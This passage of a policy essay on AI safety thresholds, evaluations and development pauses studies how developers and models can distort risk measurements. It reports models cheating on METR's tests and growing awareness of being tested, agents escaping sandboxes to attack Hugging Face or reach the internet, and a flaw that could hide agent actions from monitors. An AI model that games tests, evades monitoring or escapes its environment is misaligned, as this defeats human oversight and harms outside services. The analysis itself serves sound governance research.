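American export controls on chips provide a clear example, though they aren't a safety trigger. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

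Rules based on training compute invite the same response, because a developer decides how much compute to use before it starts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine ways to produce a highly capable model while staying below such a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the four techniques they identify:

- giving a smaller trained model extra training for particular tasks (fine-tuning)
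- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- using far more compute than usual when the model answers questions.

Fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one can also give it comparable abilities with much less compute.

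Inference compute, the compute a model uses while answering, is the hardest to fit into these rules because it requires no additional training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could undermine training-compute thresholds altogether, though it doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, released in 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without much more research.

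The gap remained in September 2026. *Beyond Training* compared the existing legal regimes and found that all of them count training compute and none attaches any duty to inference. Even the most detailed technical defence it reviewed of the EU's threshold left enforcement on inference as an open problem.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a thousandfold excess of inference counts as roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute. With that much inference, a model trained with 5 × 10²³ calculations, a twentieth of the EU threshold, would count as having used five times the threshold.

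This would close part of the gap but make the rule much harder to apply. A developer knows its training compute before release, but inference compute can vary between customers and increase later, so a model under the threshold at release could later exceed it. With the conversion, compute thresholds would lose some of the simplicity that makes them attractive.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that heavy inference is also an expensive way to avoid regulation, because it raises the cost of every use of the model. That should discourage a company with millions of customers, but it would matter less to one that used the model internally for a few valuable tasks, such as AI research.

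There is no well-documented case of a developer choosing one of these techniques to avoid a safety threshold. They all have ordinary commercial uses, so that motive would be hard to prove. The motive makes little difference to the regulator, since the rule doesn't cover the model either way.

### Testing weakly or late

A developer can also keep a score low by trying less hard to find out what its model can do. Outsiders would struggle to notice, because a deliberately weak test looks the same as an accidentally weak one. No public case shows a developer deliberately using weak tests to avoid a trigger.

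The closest thing to evidence of gaming is criticism from competitors. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's new policy, mentions that Noam Brown of OpenAI had criticised the tests Anthropic used to rule out dangerous AI research abilities as not good enough. Even if he was right, this doesn't show that Anthropic wanted weak tests.

Selective retesting can bias results even when each test is sound. If a model scores above the threshold, staff may look for a fault and run the test again. If it scores below, they may accept the result. Suppose a model's true score is 5 points above the threshold and the standard deviation of test scores is also 5 points. The model would score below the threshold on a single test 16 percent of the time. If the developer can repeat the test up to twice and accepts the first score below the threshold, that chance rises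 to 40 percent, assuming independent errors. The developer might have a sincere and sensible reason for each repeat. It could avoid this bias by deciding in advance how many times to run the test and reporting every result.

Late testing is a problem because a model can be dangerous before anyone has assessed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic publishes its new general risk reports every three to six months, while it releases models about every two months. The company also updates its assessment when it releases a model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model needs an update. Because the 30 days start only when the company recognises that need, a company that was slow to recognise it would have longer to respond. There is no sign that Anthropic has exploited this weakness.

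### Reading doubtful results favourably

Karnofsky's account of Anthropic in February 2026 is the best evidence of pressure on a company's own risk assessment. It concerns two high thresholds in the company's old policy, one for more serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and the other for dramatically speeding up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years.

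People generally understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time except pausing development, perhaps for years, or putting so much effort into security that the effect would be similar. Staff knew that declaring that either threshold had been crossed could severely damage the company, and Karnofsky thought it would bring little visible public benefit.

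He writes that there seemed to be "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure and wished it weren't there. He argues that people can describe the risk more honestly under the new policy because a bad conclusion no longer obliges the company to stop.

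This testimony is valuable because few insiders publicly admit that their employer's rules were distorting its judgement. But Karnofsky was defending his own rewrite of those rules, and he gives no example of a result that anyone misread because of the pressure he describes.

The contrast with May 2025 makes his account more believable. Anthropic openly declared its doubts about Claude Opus 4 then, when the required safeguards still allowed the release. It apparently found it much harder to consider a declaration that might stop its work for years. Two cases can't prove that the size of the response made the difference, though the D/k calculation predicts that it would.

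One critic, aysja, who commented on Karnofsky's post, drew a different conclusion from the same account. The commenter argued that pressure to misrepresent the risk casts serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, yet the company had responded by committing to even less. Removing the pause takes away one reason to call a dangerous model safe. But the conflict between commercial success and safety remains and will probably grow, and Anthropic is now freer to release a dangerous model.

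Karnofsky replied that he meant the psychological pressure anyone might feel about admitting a mistake, not pressure from executives. He didn't accept that such feelings amount to a failure of governance. His reply makes the episode less sinister, but the problem is no smaller. If sincere people feel this pressure even when nobody is pressuring them, appointing more honest staff won't remove it.

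Mowshowitz agreed with aysja that a company which can't trust its own measurements when a pause is near has shown the limits of self-government, though he thought Anthropic had at least failed gracefully by noticing the problem. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that Anthropic was still "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports. They still supported the change on balance, since they thought honesty about what the company would do was better than a promise it wouldn't keep.

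These criticisms suggest that Anthropic should have had outsiders do the measuring instead of weakening the rule. That would be the better remedy if a pause by one company would reduce the danger, because the pause would then happen when it should. But Karnofsky believes that a pause by Anthropic alone would probably achieve little and might be counterproductive. If he is right, an honest assessor would only make a bad rule trigger a pause more reliably. The distortion he describes is a good reason not to let Anthropic judge its own models under the old rule, but he needs the separate argument about pausing alone to justify abandoning the rule.

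Vague thresholds are also easier to interpret favourably. *The current state of RSPs* proposes the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and prominent sceptic about catastrophic risk. A safety policy passes if a company would still behave safely under it, or at least fail in a way everyone could see, even if the person in charge thought the whole concern was mostly nonsense. According to the post, nobody knows how to write a policy that passes without being extremely conservative. In its new recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic asks companies for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. As Mowshowitz points out, a company that decides for itself whether its argument is strong can always find one it likes.

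### Moving the line

A developer that controls its own policy can change the threshold, which is simpler than influencing the result. Anthropic's old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Reaching it required Anthropic to set out how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. As Williams and Freund explain, the February 2026 version dropped this threshold and kept only a much higher one for AI research, which applies to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

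Anthropic's revision is a documented case of a company changing its own threshold, but it isn't clearly a case of gaming. The company published the change and gave general reasons for revising the policy. Mowshowitz thinks there should be another threshold somewhere between current abilities and an extreme acceleration of research. In a companion post, he also accuses the company of changing some earlier requirements when they became inconvenient. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* makes a similar accusation about the 2025 release of Claude Opus 4, claiming that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises.

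Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company moved a threshold because it had learned something or because a model was about to cross it. A company could make this easier to judge by testing its next few models against both the old threshold and the new one. It could still follow the new one, but everyone would see what the change had allowed.

### When the model distorts the measurement

Unlike a bank's capital ratio, which doesn't change when a regulator reads it, an AI model can behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. The model's behaviour can therefore distort the result, as can the developer's. This can happen even if the model doesn't understand the trigger, because training that rewards high scores can be enough to produce behaviour that makes a test unreliable.

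METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

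| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this method puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It compares the other results to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds barefoot and more than 3,000 in boots, a gap too large for the scale to be trusted. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

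If a policy had required new safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, whether Sol reached the threshold would have depended only on the scoring method. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

Cheating can cause either kind of error. If testers count it as success, they may overestimate the model's capability and raise a false alarm. If they count it as failure, they may miss a model that could have solved the task honestly.

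METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but when METR's own measurement failed, METR had to rely partly on evidence from the company it was assessing.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that signs of this awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run. One experimental run can't show how common the problem is in released models. The true figure could also be higher, because researchers can count only the awareness they detect.

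METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious. OpenAI had caught incidents through its own monitoring and told METR about them, which suggested that it would also notice more serious problems. By the same reasoning, a future model that seemed much better behaved could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. An ordinary test before release can't distinguish a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

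Training can undermine any trigger based on bad behaviour. If a developer trains a model until the warning sign disappears, the training may have removed the danger or only the sign. The sign stays more useful if the developer doesn't train against it. METR praised OpenAI for not training against warning signs in the model's written reasoning, where such training might have taught the model to conceal its intentions.

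### Changing who measures

An evaluator chosen by a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it, so a stricter system would have a public body assign the evaluator. METR's work on Sol shows how much a company can control even when its evaluator is capable and candid. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two had an informal understanding that this review would only check for confidential material, and METR says it made no changes to its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

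Anthropic has moved part of the way towards independent selection of reviewers, though it still selects them itself. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Karnofsky explains that companies hesitate to go further because an outside reviewer sees sensitive information and gains the credibility to criticise the company in public, while the company can't easily answer without revealing confidential details. Impartial reviewers may also be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. If a public body assigned the reviewer, the company could no longer pick a friendly one, but this wouldn't remove these connections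 or create more qualified people. Williams and Freund think a firm promise to use outside reviewers would encourage suitable organisations to form.

Outside reviewers also can't make a company act. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* doubted that Anthropic would hold back a model even if METR, Apollo Research or the British government's AI Security Institute told it to. Assigning reviewers means the evidence is read more honestly, but someone still has to enforce the response. A reviewer would also need the deep access METR describes to deal with a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

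### Making the measurement harder to game

Private tests make it harder for a developer to train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. Another participant in the same discussion warned that publishing detection methods and thresholds gives future models material to learn from. But outsiders can't check whether a private test is any good, and engineers can't prepare for a requirement they don't know. A reasonable compromise is to publish the threshold and the kind of ability it concerns but keep the individual tasks private. This wouldn't help if the model could recognise tests in general. The tasks also may not stay private for long if the evaluator runs the test on the developer's computers.

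Random timing addresses late testing. A developer that expects a check every three months could use a risky model internally for two months between checks. If each month instead had a one-in-three chance of a check, the average number of checks would be the same, but the developer would have a 56 percent chance of facing at least one during those two months. The evaluator would need permanent access to internal models, and staff would have to interrupt their work at short notice. Surprise checks also produce results for unfinished models, which are harder to interpret. They wouldn't fix a weak test or prevent the model from recognising that it is being tested.

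Several warning signs are harder to game than one, but only if they can't all fail for the same reason. Ten written tests provide little protection against a model that recognises written tests. Combining training compute, test results and records of real use would be stronger, because a method that hides a model's ability in one may leave it visible in another. Using all three requires more staff and more access to customers' activity, which raises privacy problems. It also produces more false alarms if any one sign can trigger the response.

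Penalties for false statements need to be large to deter lying if proof is unlikely. Suppose a company would save $200 million by concealing that a model had crossed a threshold, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone could prove it. The penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to make concealment unprofitable. Protecting employees who speak out could do more than raising the penalty, since employees are most likely to know about the concealment. If that protection raised the chance of proof to 50 percent, a penalty just above $400 million would be enough.

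Even a huge penalty for lying couldn't counter the pressure Karnofsky describes. People who give their own model the benefit of the doubt may believe everything they report, and a court would struggle to find that they lied. Heavy penalties could also lead companies to publish vaguer statements or avoid looking for evidence they would have to disclose. Requiring companies to run specified tests and report all the scores would make both harder.

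### Making the response cheaper to declare

Making the response less burdensome weakens the motive for gaming, as Anthropic's openness about Opus 4 suggests. The company's 2026 policy goes much further, since its risk reports don't block anything by themselves. Mowshowitz, who criticises most of the policy, accepts that this makes the reports more likely to be honest and complete. But a truthful report that a model is dangerous doesn't protect anyone unless somebody acts on it. If a regulator later uses these reports to stop releases, the motive for gaming will return, because the people writing them will know that a frank report could block a release.

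A developer could instead divide a heavy response into smaller steps, so that no single declaration has severe consequences. It might first isolate the model from the internet, then limit access to a few staff, and stop training only if the danger looked more likely after further tests. Smaller steps also suit a developer that is really uncertain whether the model is dangerous. However, a company that expects the later steps will still have some reason to resist the first, and a fast-moving danger may not leave time for the rest.

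## The response: what stops, how far, and what ends it

A rule that requires a pause must also specify which work has to stop, how much of it, and when it may start again. In 2026 OpenAI stopped or slowed parts of its work several times and Anthropic postponed a major training run, so we can now compare the rules with what companies did.

### Kinds of response

Responses differ in how much they cost, how soon they help and how easily a developer can undo them.

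| Response | Main cost | Time before it helps | Ease of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one job | The job's unfinished work | Seconds to hours | Easy, because staff can start another |
| Monitor the model more closely | Computing power and false alarms | Weeks, if the system doesn't exist yet | Easy |
| Tighten security | Engineers' time and slower research | Weeks or months | Possible, but rarely worth it |
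| Restrict who can use the model | Lost sales and less help for legitimate users | None, if it applies from release | Easy |
| Hold back the release | Lost sales and ground lost to competitors | None | Easy, except for the lost time |
| Halt training | Delay to every later model | Minutes | Easy, except for the lost time |

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Milder responses can also inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards for Astra might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but a task sent to the model through other software stops.

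A halt is quick to begin but doesn't make a model any safer. It is mostly useful for giving engineers the weeks they need to do security work that does. A developer can often replace the halt with a narrower restriction before long. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided job by job what else could resume.

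It also matters whether the developer can undo what it allows. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after release. If it publishes the weights, no later response can get them back, so any rule for that model has to take effect before publication.

### One large step or several small ones

A developer can attach all its safeguards to one threshold or add them gradually as the evidence of danger grows. The C/L cut-off for a single response extends to this case. Let q be the probability of danger, L the harm if nobody responds, c the cost of one measure, and a the share of L that the measure prevents beyond what earlier measures already do. The measure is worth adding when

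q > c/(aL)

Suppose L is 100 and a developer has these options, again with invented numbers:

| Measure | Cost | Share of the harm it prevents | Worth adding when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| Hold on release | 10 | 40% | 25% |
| Halt to training | 15 | 20% | 75% |

A single rule that imposed all three would prevent all the harm but carry a loss of 27, so it would be worth applying when q was above 27 percent. If q is 10 percent, the single rule does nothing and the expected loss is 10, while the gradual rule adds monitoring and reduces the expected loss to 8. If q is 50 percent, the single rule carries a loss of 27, while the gradual rule has an expected loss of 22 and does not yet halt training. The two rules give the same result when q is above 75 percent.

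Smaller steps also weaken the motive to hide a high score, provided they are far enough apart. By the D/k calculation, if one declaration costs a developer 60 and hiding costs 2 per point, it is worthwhile to hide up to 30 points. Six steps that cost 10 each, spaced 10 points apart, reduce that to 5 points. But if the steps are only 4 points apart, a model just past the last one is about 20 points past the first. Hiding those 20 points costs about 40 and avoids all six steps, which would have cost 60. The spacing is wide enough when each extra point of capability adds less to the developer's costs than it would cost to hide.

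A gradual rule needs a test that works well across the whole range, not just near a single threshold. A gradual rule also gives people more decisions to argue about, and outsiders are less likely to notice a skipped small step than a skipped halt. If a model passes several thresholds between tests, the developer has to apply all the corresponding responses at once, so it needs the most drastic one ready from the beginning.

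Company frameworks contain some gradual elements. Google DeepMind (2025) applies safety and security measures before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels, High and Critical, but the company promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding.

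### Limiting the computing power for new capabilities

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is the most detailed proposal for a gradual response imposed by a government. It would require American AI companies to use a minimum share of their computing power for serving customers and another for safety research. The suggested minimums are 70 and 25 percent, which would leave 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies could still earn money from existing models while progress slowed.

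Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check these shares. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from elsewhere, since either would still let them use customer service for research.

Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety share for ordinary research would then pay the full cost while its competitors benefited. But if companies had to publish too much, they might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The group therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent for safety, adjusting the publication rules until they work, and only then moving to 25 percent.

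The government would adjust the minimums as it measured the models' capabilities, preferably with some private tests. The proposal gives no formula for these adjustments. If the two minimums together rise from 80 to 85 percent, the share left for capability research falls by a quarter, from 20 to 15 percent. If they rise from 90 to 95 percent, it falls by half, from 10 to 5 percent. Because equal increases cut the remaining share by a larger fraction each time, a regulator would probably do better to set that share directly.

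Adjusting the shares matters because constant shares would slow progress mostly while models were still relatively weak, according to AI Futures Project. It would rather have the extra time later, when the risk is greater and AI systems are more useful for safety research. One alternative would forbid companies to use a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would slow progress less at first and more later, because the delay matters most when new models are speeding up research the most.

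All of this depends on honest capability measurements, and a company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking the company's research for attempts to weaken the model.

The proposal's stopgap is a complete pause, which the government could impose by requiring companies to use all their computing power for customers. This is easy to define and needs little preparation, although companies could still generate data to train on later. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, for which its members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose such limits now. They worked out the proposals in about a week and describe them as tentative, so the percentages are best read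 as examples.

### What the rules required for Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in August and September 2026 are the best test so far of a company's rule for its highest danger level. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release and suitable security during development. If a model is rated Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

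OpenAI had not written that standard when it published the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique from AI Lab Watch, pointed out the gap. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, the company was still promising a revision.

The wording also sets a strange condition for ending the halt, since OpenAI would only have to *specify* the safeguards. Another part of the framework is stricter. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is being developed, and additional safeguards for a model that the company only forecasts will reach that level.

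OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, though slowing development is milder than halting it.

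OpenAI then looked for better evidence. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level.

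In the same announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to give its most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more people working on defence. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. OpenAI relied on separate filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve requests that Astra did not refuse.

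Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on when Astra became Critical. If that happened on 7 August, when the company could no longer rule out that level, OpenAI should have halted further development until it had specified its standard, but it paused only part of the work. If Astra became Critical on 1 September, the date of the formal finding, the duty to halt never took effect because OpenAI already had safeguards it considered sufficient.

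The framework's wording allows the second interpretation, which is a weakness because the company decides when to make the finding. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this problem by putting the burden of proof on the company.

The partial pause may still have been better than a complete one. Stopping all work on Astra would have stopped the tests that showed how dangerous it was, and OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved jobs to the more secure systems. The rule as written leaves the company to decide how much of "further development" to stop. A better rule would forbid training that makes the model more capable and explicitly allow testing.

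### The pauses of 2026

| What stopped | What prompted it | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | The July attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
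| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | The warning of 7 August | Different for each job | The job met the requirements |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | An agent's escape to the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Tests of the defences, followed by repairs |
| The start of Anthropic's next large training run | Management's wish for a higher standard | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

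Only the partial stop to work on Astra has a clear basis in a published rule, and even then the company chose a milder response than the strictest reading of that rule required. The others look like decisions made at the time.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI traces the activity to an internal research model that it had never meant to release. Its safety framework, built mainly around capability thresholds, included little that applied to this incident. The closest provision required OpenAI to review its safeguards if it found evidence that they were not working as expected, but did not require a pause.

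Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained the August slowdown by saying that the company had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Because that promise depends on what the company feels, it leaves almost everything to the company's judgement at the time.

The attack also suggests that a quick, narrow response could have achieved more than the long pause that followed. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert at the point in the recording about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Stopping the agents' jobs immediately might have prevented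 the break-in. The replay was an easier test than live monitoring because the engineers already knew what kind of attack to look for, but an alert could have come many hours later and still preceded the break-in.

In September, an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. When its search tool didn't help, it found a misconfigured network service and used it to question a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the system should have stopped the run automatically but didn't, and staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

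The escape was modest, but it is the clearest failure of an automatic response in the 2026 record. The machinery behind the response failed even though the warning sign worked. An exchange would probably have found such a fault in one of its regular tests. OpenAI's Control Room, introduced in November, is a sensible repair. As IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains, it works in the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so it can stop a job that has no working off switch of its own.

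Besides stopping the run, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and decided never to resume training the model involved. No published rule required such a broad pause after a limited escape. The pause may still have been reasonable, because this was the second escape in about two months and the automatic stop had failed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, though no incident had prompted the delay. In August the company had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei wanted to hold the company to a higher safety standard and would extend the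 delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had also recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier, so at that rate a six-week delay would postpone as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, although the delay may have had nothing to do with it.

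### How a pause ends

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and routes to the internet. Engineers fixed these, improved the monitoring and shutdown systems, and restarted training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company concluded it had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. That does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or routes that are easy to exploit but also easy to notice.

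A passed test is the most natural release condition for a safety pause, since it connects the end of the pause to the danger that began it. But a test can only show so much. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, one can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about

3/n

of such cases. After 300 clean tests, that is 1 percent. A model that misbehaved once in 200 attempts would pass all 300 about 22 percent of the time, and would then misbehave about 50 times in 10,000 real tasks.

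The tests also have to cover the right situations. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI built tests based on the Hugging Face attack. Each gave a model a very hard task and a chance to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. This is good evidence about how Astra responds to that kind of opportunity to cheat, but weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has seen yet.

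People can plan for a fixed end date, as traders can with a 15-minute halt. It works best when the developer knows how long the repairs will take. If the developer guesses wrong, work restarts before the safeguard is ready or stays on hold after it is. A fixed minimum pause can prevent a hurried restart, but it also reduces the reward for finishing early.

Anthropic's delay has a minimum length, with a decision at the end. It resembles a pause that expires unless someone renews it. Companies may be more willing to start such a pause because it can't continue for years just because nobody lifts it. But if the evidence is still unclear on the last day, work resumes by default. In OpenAI's September pause, training stayed off by default until the company was satisfied. The choice of default matters most when more weeks of testing may not settle whether a model is safe.

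Requiring outside approval to end a pause would keep a developer from declaring its own repairs sufficient, but none of the 2026 pauses seem to have had this requirement. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs three weeks after training resumed. Requiring them to verify the repairs before training resumed would have lengthened the pause, perhaps by only a few days if they already had access.

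Some responses outlast the pause. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored collection of web pages so that they can still learn to browse. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company hasn't explained what those improvements would look like. Such a vague release condition would be a serious fault in a halt to training, because staff wouldn't know what to work towards and managers could declare success whenever they liked. It is more tolerable here because training can continue offline, and a developer can keep a safeguard that causes fairly little disruption indefinitely without much harm.

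The restart can be dangerous too. AI Futures Project warns that a long international slowdown could leave much computing power unused for capability research, which would allow very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed. A company that collects data and plans experiments during a pause could make a similar but smaller jump when work resumes. Work should therefore restart in stages. OpenAI did this in August, running smaller jobs under stricter controls before restarting its largest run. It still held back some experimental runs afterwards.

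### Making a stop the default

A developer could avoid much of the argument about when to stop by requiring a reason to continue. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a developer must have an accepted safety case before each stage of training or release, a missing or unconvincing one is enough to stop the work.

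By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases alongside its safety reviews between stages. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed releases and was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The process remains largely internal.

A default stop differs from an ordinary trigger when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that of 100 models, 60 are clearly safe, 5 are clearly dangerous and 35 are uncertain. An ordinary trigger, which requires proof of danger, stops 5 models, while a default stop, which requires proof of safety, stops 40. If a tenth of the uncertain models are dangerous, the default stop catches 3 or 4 more dangerous models but also stops about 31 harmless ones. By the C/L cut-off, stopping the uncertain models is worthwhile only if the harm from a stop is less than a tenth of the harm it prevents when a model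 is dangerous. A default stop is therefore easier to justify for a short hold before a risky training run than for a pause that might last years.

AI Futures Project's preferred system centres on safety cases. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from a company's work over a coming period, and the government would set a maximum. A company could stay below that maximum by slowing down. It could also do so by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved or by choosing a less efficient but safer design, neither of which a compute limit rewards.

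The group's example is a limit of roughly 1 percent a month on the risk that AI irreversibly takes control from humanity. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total would be about 42 percent. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60 percent. The group accepts that this limit is enormously high, but believes even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to achieve. A better rule might limit the total risk as well as the monthly rate, so that a company couldn't keep adding another 1 percent every month.

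A risk limit also gives the assessors a lot of power. The group expects companies to pressure them, and notes that a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. A limit on computing power is cruder but easier to check, so the group suggests starting with the simpler measures and moving towards risk limits as governments and assessors gain experience.

At the end of November, hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI proposed a version for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a series of shared capability limits that a company could pass only after proving its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing, which OpenAI has found harder as models become more capable. The limits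 could rise as safety methods improved. If every company followed the same standard, those that took more care would no longer fall behind because of it.

OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. Perplexity alone would be a poor warning sign, so the limits would have to rely heavily on the other tests. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

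## Company commitments: escape clauses, competitors and the power to rewrite

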